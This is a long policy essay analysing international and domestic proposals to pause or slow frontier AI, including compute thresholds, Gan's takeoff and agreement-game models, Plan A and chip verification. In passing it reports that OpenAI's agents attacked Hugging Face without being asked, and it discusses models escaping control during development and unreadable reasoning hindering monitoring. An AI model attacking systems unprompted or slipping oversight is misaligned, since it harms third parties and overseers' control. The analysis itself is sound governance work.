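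Undeclared clusters need other measures. The draft treaty limits their memory as well as their speed, partly to make distributed training harder. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise it. Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, though this would require more intrusive searches. These measures might not stop a determined state, but they would slow a secret project and make it involve more people, any of whom might report it, which is why the treaty offers whistleblowers asylum.

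### What a ban would give up

A halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, along with losses to industry and investors, the end of the American lead in AI and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. But they would let people keep using existing models and would exempt safe applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars, in some cases even above the 10^24 limit. The exemptions would preserve many specialised benefits but not those that depend on better general-purpose AI, which AI companies expect to be most valuable for science.

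Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on the probability of disaster. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and few people would disagree if they believed the number. But that estimate comes from surveys and public statements, and growth models can't confirm or refute it. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer a much milder policy.

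People would give up less under a later ban, because they could keep using the better models that developers had trained in the meantime. But those models might already be dangerous, and Barnett expects that growing dependence on AI would make the public less willing to accept further restraint.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Another objection is that compute thresholds are meant only to pick out the few models that deserve closer examination, and that tests of those models' actual capabilities should decide what happens next. EU law partly works this way. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate models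 itself.

Setting a threshold wrong does less harm when it is used as a filter than when it is used as a ban. If the threshold is too low, a harmless model goes through some unnecessary tests. If it is too high, regulators can still act when they learn of a problem. A filter therefore suits risks that appear gradually, and regulators don't have to find a single correct number.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly. They use FLOP because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Testing afterwards is too late if the model is unsafe to create or can't be verifiably deleted. The EU's definition is narrower still in this respect, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models used for research before they go on the market.

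Whether to use a filter or a ban therefore depends on the kind of harm. If a model might help criminals write malware, a filter followed by tests is cheaper and probably good enough, provided the developer keeps control of the weights. But if a model might escape control during development, only a limit that applies before training offers any protection, and that limit has to fall as algorithms improve.

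## Slowing down in one country alone

A training ban like this needs the consent of rival governments, but a government can slow its own companies without it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP. Pacing means controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. The employees wanted an international effort to develop the tools for this, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

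Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. The essay proposes three steps, with training continuing throughout. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

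The White House Accord of 29 September took up part of this. Six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

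Most critics say that any slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in the headline of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. President Trump's version, reported by Chen in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, was that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, the Chinese newspaper in Chen's report, instead called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China. That claim had some basis, because Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip exports and on copying American models. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too.

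### Four ways to slow down at home

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, turns the general idea into four rules that a government could impose on its own companies:

- a temporary pause, enforced for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve customers
- fixed shares of compute, such as at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities
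- a ban on using new models for AI research, so that only models at least nine months old could help build the next ones
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by independent assessors

Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could read.

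The group regards the risk ceiling as the best of the four if assessors are competent, because it slows companies only when slowing down makes them safer. In response to the objection about China, the group says that China might slow down too, and that it would have less to copy if American companies moved more slowly. Even if neither happened, the United States would have some time. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

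### Gan's takeoff model

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model that can compare these rules when a rival keeps racing. Its numbers describe a scenario, and the most important ones are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
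| Risk of catastrophe from the leader at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Risk under strict safety regulation | 40 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Follower's lag | 6 months | Middle of the AI Futures Project's range |
| Follower's catch-up time | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of installed compute | 4x a year | Gan's assumption |
| Follower's rate of safety learning | Half the leader's | Gan's assumption |

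The takeoff is a period that hasn't begun. It starts when AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, C, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. With K for installed compute and x for the share that goes to capability research, the leader advances at the rate:

dC/dt = φ(C) × (x × K)^ε

The first term, φ(C), is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the takeoff as AI contributes more to research. The elasticity, ε, is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. At full speed, half the compute goes to research, 5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. Progress accelerates, with the first half of the capability scale taking 15 months and the second half taking three.

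Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later stage less dangerous:

monthly risk = (risk from existing models + risk from training stronger ones) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the ordinary 5 percent share cuts all later risk by 64 percent. At full speed, three-quarters of the risk falls in the second half of the capability scale, so knowledge gained early reduces risk during the most dangerous months.

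The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If G is the gap in capability and a is the speed of the follower's own research:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The raw lead is the time the follower needs to cover the gap at its current speed, or G / (a + δG). If the leader stops, the follower slows down as the gap closes because there is less left to learn from the leader. Near the end, the follower has only its own research.

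Suppose the follower is six units behind and moves one unit a month, with 0.8 of that from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Its raw lag is six months. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 0.4, so its speed drops to 0.6. The first three units take a little under four months and the last three take more than eight. Closing the whole gap takes 12 months, twice the raw lag.

For a follower whose own research runs at constant speed, the general formula is:

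catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G / a

Here u measures diffusion relative to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is close to zero, the catch-up time is the same as the raw lead. The larger u is, the longer catching up takes relative to the lead.

However, the 12 months are an input. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated what share of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion to produce both. Nobody has measured this share. It is 81 percent in the full model, where research speeds up over time. The simpler formula gives 80 percent for a six-month lead, 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

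The evidence on open-weight models suggests that the inputs may overstate the leader's advantage. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were only about three months behind the best closed ones. If diffusion supplied the same 80 percent of progress, a three-month lead would last six months after a halt.

The follower's own research may also be faster than the calibration implies. In the model, it runs at 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace when both have the same capability. The leader could match that pace with 1.7 percent of its compute, and Chinese developers probably have more than that share. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. If research compute differed by the same factor, the follower's own research would run at about 30 percent of the leader's pace. When Gan sets the figure at 27 percent, the catch-up time falls from 12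 months to about nine.

### How slow the leader can go

A leading country can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely if it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Diffusion can't carry the follower past the leader, because it stops once the follower catches up. If the leader progresses more slowly than that, the follower will overtake it unless the leader finishes the takeoff first.

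A leader that slows down can stay ahead but have less time to stop if something goes wrong. In the simple example, if the leader moves at half a unit a month, the gap settles at 2.25 units and the leader never loses its position. But if it then halted, its rival could catch up within about seven months instead of 12.

In the full model, the leader has to keep about 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research to stay ahead permanently. The share is this low because the calibrated follower does little research. If the follower moved at 30 percent of the leader's pace, the same formula would give 4.5 percent, just under the 5 percent that the AI Futures Project proposes to leave for capability research.

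### Comparing the rules when a rival is racing

Gan calculated the total risk of catastrophe from either country under different rules for the leader, while the follower continues at full speed. In the main version, the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the takeoff. In the other version, each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff.

| Rule for the leader | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both continue to the end | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
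|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% | 0 months |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% | 4.5 months |
| 2.5% research, 5% safety | 57% | 83% | 2.9 months |
| 25% safety, research not limited | 57% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 67% | 0 months |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% | 0 months |
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% | 9.9 months |
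| Only older models used for research | 87% | 97% | 3.9 months |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% | 1.5 months |

The pause with safety research does best in the main version because it moves half the leader's compute into safety, raising the safety share from 5 to 55 percent. Knowledge then accumulates about 2.2 times as fast, and a year of this removes roughly 89 percent of the risk at every later stage. The pause delays advanced AI only briefly, since chips keep accumulating and the leader restarts with four times the compute. Gan's equation implies that the leader would finish after about 23 months, five months later than at full speed. If the same compute goes to customers, the pause leaves a risk of 71 percent. The AI Futures Project's simplest option, which reserves all compute for customers, therefore looks much weaker than a pause that moves compute into safety research.

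All this assumes that safety research can make good use of 11 times its usual share of compute. Gan assumes diminishing returns, but nobody has tested that assumption at anything close to this scale.

The fixed 5 percent share carries more risk than the pause in the main version, but it delays the end of the takeoff much more, to about 33 months by the same equation. Those extra 15 months are within the "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. The fixed share also leaves a margin for error. A 12-month pause uses up the entire lead, so the rival would overtake if its true catch-up time were nine months. Under the fixed share, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months. A government unsure about its rival's abilities could reasonably choose the fixed share despite the higher risk shown in the table.

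The risk and the best time to pause also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts 36 months at full speed, the leader's best pause leaves a risk of 49 percent instead of 29 percent and begins after about 15 months instead of immediately.

### Why the risk ceiling backfires

A risk ceiling, the rule the AI Futures Project likes best, comes last in Gan's ranking, below even an unrestricted race. It hardly affects a company while its models are weak, but slows it late in the takeoff, when each month is most dangerous. Without a rival, this helps a little, lowering the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent. With a rival, the follower nearly catches up while the leader waits, leaving two very capable systems, one built with much less safety knowledge. The risk from the follower rises from 13 percent in the race to 47 percent under the ceiling.

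The restriction to older models fails for the same reason. It has little effect at first and slows research most when new models would have helped most. Fixed compute shares instead spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

The AI Futures Project makes a serious argument for slowing down late, which is that more capable models can do better safety research, so a month gained late should be worth more than a month gained early. Gan's calibration excludes this effect by assuming that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at any level of capability. Gan's model also has a fixed ceiling, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China sped up.

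The AI Futures Project judged that a regime of risk ceilings could reduce the danger to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. Gan used this figure to set how much safety knowledge a pause produces, but then found that a risk ceiling increases risk. They can't both be right about the ceiling. Gan's result is a good reason to test any domestic rule against a racing rival, but it doesn't establish that risk ceilings increase risk by 17 points.

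The two sides agree on more than the ranking suggests. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if a rival can easily steal or distill the leader's models, spending more time at lower capability may be better. Gan's follower gets four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader, which is close to that case.

### If the leader's arrival doesn't end the danger

The low risk figures in the main version depend on the leader making the whole world safe when it finishes. It might do this with a defence against other countries' AI, but the model includes no mechanism for this. If the follower can still cause a catastrophe on its way to the same level, the risk after a 12-month pause rises from 29 to 94 percent, only slightly below the 99 percent in a race. This is because the pause makes the leader's own AI much safer but hardly reduces the danger from the follower's.

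The best rule in the table is now the slowest one, with 0.85 percent of compute in research. Under it, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, after 47 months, so both dangers end together. The follower has also had more time to learn about safety. But the leader has lost its lead by then, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear.

A pause works much better if safety also improves in the rival country. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after a pause would fall from 94 percent to 62, while the risk in a full-speed race would fall only from 99 percent to 94. If the follower kept its own slower rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a pause would be 47 percent. A country acting alone can encourage this by publishing its safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes for other reasons, but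 a racing rival might not use the findings.

### Export controls and security

A government can also lengthen its lead by slowing the follower. Export controls on chips mainly reduce the follower's own research. Security against theft and limits on distillation reduce diffusion to the follower. Amodei supports both kinds of measure, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

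In the model, for small cuts, each 1 percent reduction in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time by 1 percent of the raw lead. Each 1 percent reduction in diffusion lengthens it by 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a catch-up time of 12 months and a lead of six, the two are equally effective, and a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. With the same catch-up time, cutting diffusion is twice as effective as cutting the follower's research if the lead is four months, and half as effective if the lead is eight.

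Larger changes in the full model have these effects:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk after the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Security appears more effective in the table, which compares halving diffusion with cutting the follower's research by only a quarter. In the simple example, halving either one lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16.5. The two measures may differ more in difficulty than in benefit, and Gan doesn't account for difficulty. Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, slowing the follower's research by a quarter would require cutting its research compute by about 44 percent. Halving diffusion might be harder still, since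 ideas are harder to contain than chips.

Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also credits export controls with part of the democracies' lead in compute. The company competes with Chinese developers and benefits from such controls, though that doesn't make the claim wrong. In the model, chips matter most in the last part of the catch-up, when the follower has little left to copy, and they matter more over time because the follower's research grows with its compute.

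Gan's model assumes that diffusion closes the gap gradually. A rival that stole the leader's weights would close it at once, and no pause would then be safe. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined state. It suggests that slower progress, if security improved rapidly at the same time, might even produce a larger lead when it matters most. Gan's model can't be used to test this, because it keeps the rate of diffusion constant.

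### Racing between companies at home

A government that slows its AI industry also has to deal with competition among its own companies. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), applies the takeoff model to three companies in one country, without a foreign rival. In the model, racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would extend the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent.

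Each of the three companies demands about 33 times as much risk reduction for one more month of delay as they would if they decided jointly, for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' value. Each is also more likely to become the market leader if it arrives early.

Gan assumed the racing speed by setting the research share at 50 percent, then calculated how strongly the market would have to reward early arrival to produce that share, so the strength of the reward is not evidence about real companies. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest for market leadership explains less than half of the gap on average.

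If one company voluntarily cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent of compute to 35, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what a rule for all three would achieve. Safety requirements without a speed limit also lose some of their effect, because companies respond by moving more of their remaining compute into research. If every company must put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the risk falls only to 54 percent. On this account, the White House Accord could make companies somewhat safer but wouldn't slow them down.

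A foreign rival rules out the best domestic agreement, because the common rule would leave only 0.06 percent of compute for research and the follower from the first paper would overtake after about 14 months. Among rules that keep the lead and leave safety spending at 5 percent, the best one allows 2.5 percent for research and carries a risk of 57 percent. In the companion paper, the companies' ideal openness at home is to publish every capability advance immediately. This would end the domestic race, since no company could get ahead, but foreign developers could read the results too.

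In Gan's simulations of these domestic rules, the foreign follower races at full speed whether the leader stops, slows down or speeds up. Other race models focus on how rivals respond to each other. Gan describes Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) as studying how countries choose their level of safety when uncertain about each other's capabilities, and how that uncertainty affects the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as summarised in Gan's companion paper, find that two competing firms can go on racing forever if the danger is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. If governments behave the same way, a rival that recognised a 75 percent risk would have its own reasons to slow down, and Gan's figures for one-sided restraint would be too pessimistic. A rival that saw little danger, or suspected the leader of continuing in secret, would behave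 much more like the follower in Gan's simulations.

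## A verified pause between two rival countries

Slowing down is less risky for a government if its rival slows down too. In Gan's takeoff model, a leader that pauses alone has to restart within 12 months or lose its lead, but two countries that pause together keep the same gap for as long as both comply. Both can continue safety research during the pause. If the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a full-speed race to 27 percent with a 12-month mutual pause, 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. If each country stays dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the risk with a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

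These figures assume that nobody cheats. A country that secretly continued its research could overtake a rival that kept its promise, so each side needs to know that it would discover cheating in time to respond.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, describes such a pause in detail. The group calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

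In Gan's summary of the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, adds that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers still didn't know how to make AI reliably safe.

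Each country would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. Companies would also have to open their research to outsiders. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to slow research and to spread power across more companies and countries. The plan is more permissive than the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would halt advances in general-purpose AI as soon as it took effect.

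### Reasons for pausing late

Plan A lets AI advance for about six years after the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, defends this by arguing that the amount of useful safety work matters more than the length of the delay. Making superintelligence safe might take people hundreds or thousands of years, but large numbers of expert-level AI systems might do it much sooner.

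Safety research on weak models may also not apply to stronger ones. If the world had paused before the transformer was invented, then once it arrived, researchers might have had to discard most of what they had learned during the pause.

A mutual slowdown would also let companies use safer methods that are less compute-efficient. Current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read and check. Models that reason in internal numbers might be more efficient but harder to monitor. Two countries could agree to ban unreadable reasoning and use extra chips to make up for the lost performance, which would be hard for either to do in a race.

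The co-author estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. The estimate falls to 50 percent for a ten-year slowdown that relies on strict compute caps and makes no exception for safety research, and to 20 percent for no slowdown. These are one person's judgements, and the 95 percent assumes that the plan works as written. The same post gives a colleague's estimate of about 50 percent that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the risk over a five-year pause would be about 29 percent.

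### How the response window shrinks

The response window is the time a country has to detect a rival's secret advance and respond before losing its position. Gan measures it as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its research. The window shrinks during a pause if both countries keep installing chips, even though neither has improved its models.

The earlier example of a follower six units behind shows why. If it cheated as soon as the pause began, it would catch up in 12 months. If it instead waited a year while its compute quadrupled, its own research would be twice as fast, because research speed depends on the square root of compute. It would still be six units behind, but it could catch up in about eight months. After two years of waiting, it would need only about five.

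The full model gives similar results. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

### Unused compute

An older objection to pausing AI also concerns accumulated chips. If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can train far larger models as soon as it ends, and several years of progress may arrive at once. Writers on AI policy often call this unused capacity an overhang.

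The objection is weaker if a pause leads companies to buy fewer chips, although they may still want more to serve customers. A sudden restart may also be safe enough if researchers have used the pause to learn about safety. In Gan's model, a 36-month mutual pause leaves each country with 64 times as much compute, which makes research about eight times as fast at the same capability. The risk is still only 2.3 percent, because both countries have accumulated so much safety knowledge. In this model, extra compute adds risk mainly by helping a country that cheats.

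Plan A deliberately increases compute so that most progress comes from more computation, because new algorithms would leak to secret projects. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could make a breakdown of the agreement much more dangerous. Compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. If the takeoff would have lasted a year in 2030, it would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

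Under the square-root rule, a 10,000-fold increase would make research only 100 times as fast. The year would shrink to about four days, which still leaves a government very little time to act. New algorithms would also accumulate, because companies could study methods they were forbidden to use, and a cheater could adopt them all at once.

How much this matters depends on the risk without a pause. Forethought points out that someone who already expects a takeoff to cause extinction has little to lose from a faster one. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent a rapid takeoff, building more chips could create a new danger.

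### Destroying the chips

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Forethought adds that each country's chips would need the other's regular encrypted permission to keep running. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose these data centres and be left with a smaller reserve of chips, divided between them in roughly the same proportions as before the agreement.

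The plan requires governments to detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, possibly while the cheater is using millions of expert-level AI systems to defeat the inspections. It also requires them to be willing to destroy the chips. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage China from enforcing the agreement.

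Being able to destroy data centres might not be enough, because a country with chip factories and large numbers of robots could quickly rebuild them. The factories and robots would have to be destructible too, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought thinks governments would be unlikely to destroy them, and suggests giving highly reliable AI systems the power to strike data centres without human approval. This would remove the governments' hesitation, but a false alarm could then start a conflict without any human deciding to.

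### The agreement game

Gan assumes a less drastic response, in which a country that discovers cheating restarts its own programme. Gan models the agreement as a game between two governments at a single review date. Each government can pause or secretly advance, and its payoff depends on the outcome.

| Outcome for the country | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, with both countries pausing | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
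| Breakout that the rival doesn't answer | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Race, with both countries advancing | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both advance, so survival with half of the control is worth 3. The chance of survival is 90 percent when both pause, 80 percent when one advances and 60 percent when both advance. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

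Without inspections, each government does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country cheated, and w the response window in months. The probability that cheating stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−m × w). A cheater gets 3.2 if it stays hidden and 1.0 if the rival finds out and restarts. Its expected payoff, before the cost of monitoring, is:

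1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−m × w)

Cheating doesn't pay if this is no more than 2.5, so the probability of staying hidden can be at most 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable in this example because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from continuing to wait.

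Monitoring also has to be worth its cost, which is 27 × m for each country. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than that:

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

The two limits meet when w is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
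|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff from pausing falls below the 1.0 from racing. A pause planned for three years would therefore lose its support about halfway through, even if both countries complied and the gap between them stayed the same. Cooperation isn't guaranteed before then either, because in the model both governments will race if each expects the other to.

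### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
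| The full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Half as much of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion | 2.5 |
| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The cost of monitoring and the growth of compute matter most in Gan's tests. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation by about 13 months. If restarting takes one or two months, halving the cost more than offsets the delay, and cooperation lasts until month 30.6 or 25.4, respectively.

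In the physical model, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Both countries would then pay more for monitoring and be less tempted to cheat, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer if this added less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

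More evenly matched countries have less time to respond. A follower that relies mainly on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and it gains more from each new chip. If it had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. In the main example, no affordable amount of monitoring would deter it. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin, because the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months.

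If the countries have equal capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. Whether an agreement can work then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, a cheater can build that lead too quickly for the agreement to work at the baseline cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

### Weaknesses of the game

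The date in the main example depends on payoffs that Gan chose. The values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost is also hypothetical. The finding that the window shrinks as compute grows is more reliable than the figure of 18.9 months.

The assumed risks are also milder than those in the takeoff model. With the takeoff model's figures, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less risky, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

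Deterrence in the game is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to discover cheating, and 68 percent of breakouts would succeed. The 32 percent chance of failure makes cheating no better than cooperation on average. That would deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it gives little protection against one that is reckless or values control more than expected.

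With a 12-month window, limiting successful breakouts to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the minimum and about 3.5 times what either country would pay for. Even at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to cost about 70 percent less before both countries would accept it.

A successful breakout may be less valuable than the game implies. In the physical model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still completes the takeoff first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to gain a military advantage.

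The game also leaves out false alarms and the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, both of which would make agreement harder. Repeated reviews could make agreement easier, because a country that cheated would give up future cooperation.

### Applying the model to Plan A

Plan A would eventually slow the growth of compute to well below the 4x a year in Gan's example. Forethought quotes a rate of about 5x a year from 2030 to 2033, then 1.3x to 2x from 2034 to 2040, a period that covers the whole pause. In a rough recalculation that keeps the 12-month starting window and all the payoffs, slower growth extends cooperation to about month 34 at 2x a year, to about month 49 at 1.6x, and through all 60 months at 1.3x.

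Pausing later gives the follower a shorter catch-up time. In the main example, the pause begins at the start of the takeoff. Under Plan A, it begins when AI matches top human experts, by which point research is about ten times as productive. If the follower in the simple example were still six units behind but did research ten times as fast, it would catch up in about 2.5 months instead of 12. A later pause would therefore provide better AI for safety research but leave much less time to respond.

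Plan A would also make the two countries more evenly matched. Forethought reports that the United States would hold 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent in 2040, compared with 80 and 8 percent before the deal. Public research would let China catch up in algorithms too. Forethought worries that if the deal then broke down, China might win the race that followed. Gan also finds that an agreement is harder to maintain between closely matched rivals.

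Openness has advantages that this comparison leaves out. If companies publish their code, a secret algorithmic advance is less valuable, and outside experts can help regulators judge what is safe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that fully public research would give outsiders 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions, and let secret projects use 38 percent of all progress. Strict secrecy would cut the share that secret projects could use to 7 percent, but leave outsiders with almost none of the safety information.

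### Stopping the growth of compute

The window shrinks in the model because research compute grows. If the total stock of chips stopped growing, a country that cheated in the third year would have no more compute than one that cheated on the first day, and the window would stop shrinking. Stopping that growth would require limiting chip production to replacing old chips. A higher fixed quota would still let the stock grow, though more and more slowly.

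The original 12-month catch-up time includes the benefit of chips installed while the follower is catching up. If all growth ended when the pause began, the window would be about 15 months by Gan's equation. A production limit that took effect after one year would hold the window at about 10 months. One that took effect after two years would hold it at about 6.5 months, slightly less than the main example needs. These rough calculations suggest that governments should limit production early, or at least agree on a limit before the pause begins.

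A production limit wouldn't stop better algorithms from speeding up a secret project. The model leaves out this effect because research productivity in the model depends only on capability, which stays fixed during a pause.

Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new compute and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software, because this is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later if this proved dangerous, but would struggle to destroy expensive data centres that already existed. However, software leaks more easily, and the methods it produces may be harder to monitor than larger models that reason in readable text. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

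### Methods of verification

Whichever approach governments choose, they need to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that inspectors could begin with methods that need no new technology. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. A network of servers could also locate future chips by timing their replies to estimate how far away they are. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would need better protection against tampering.

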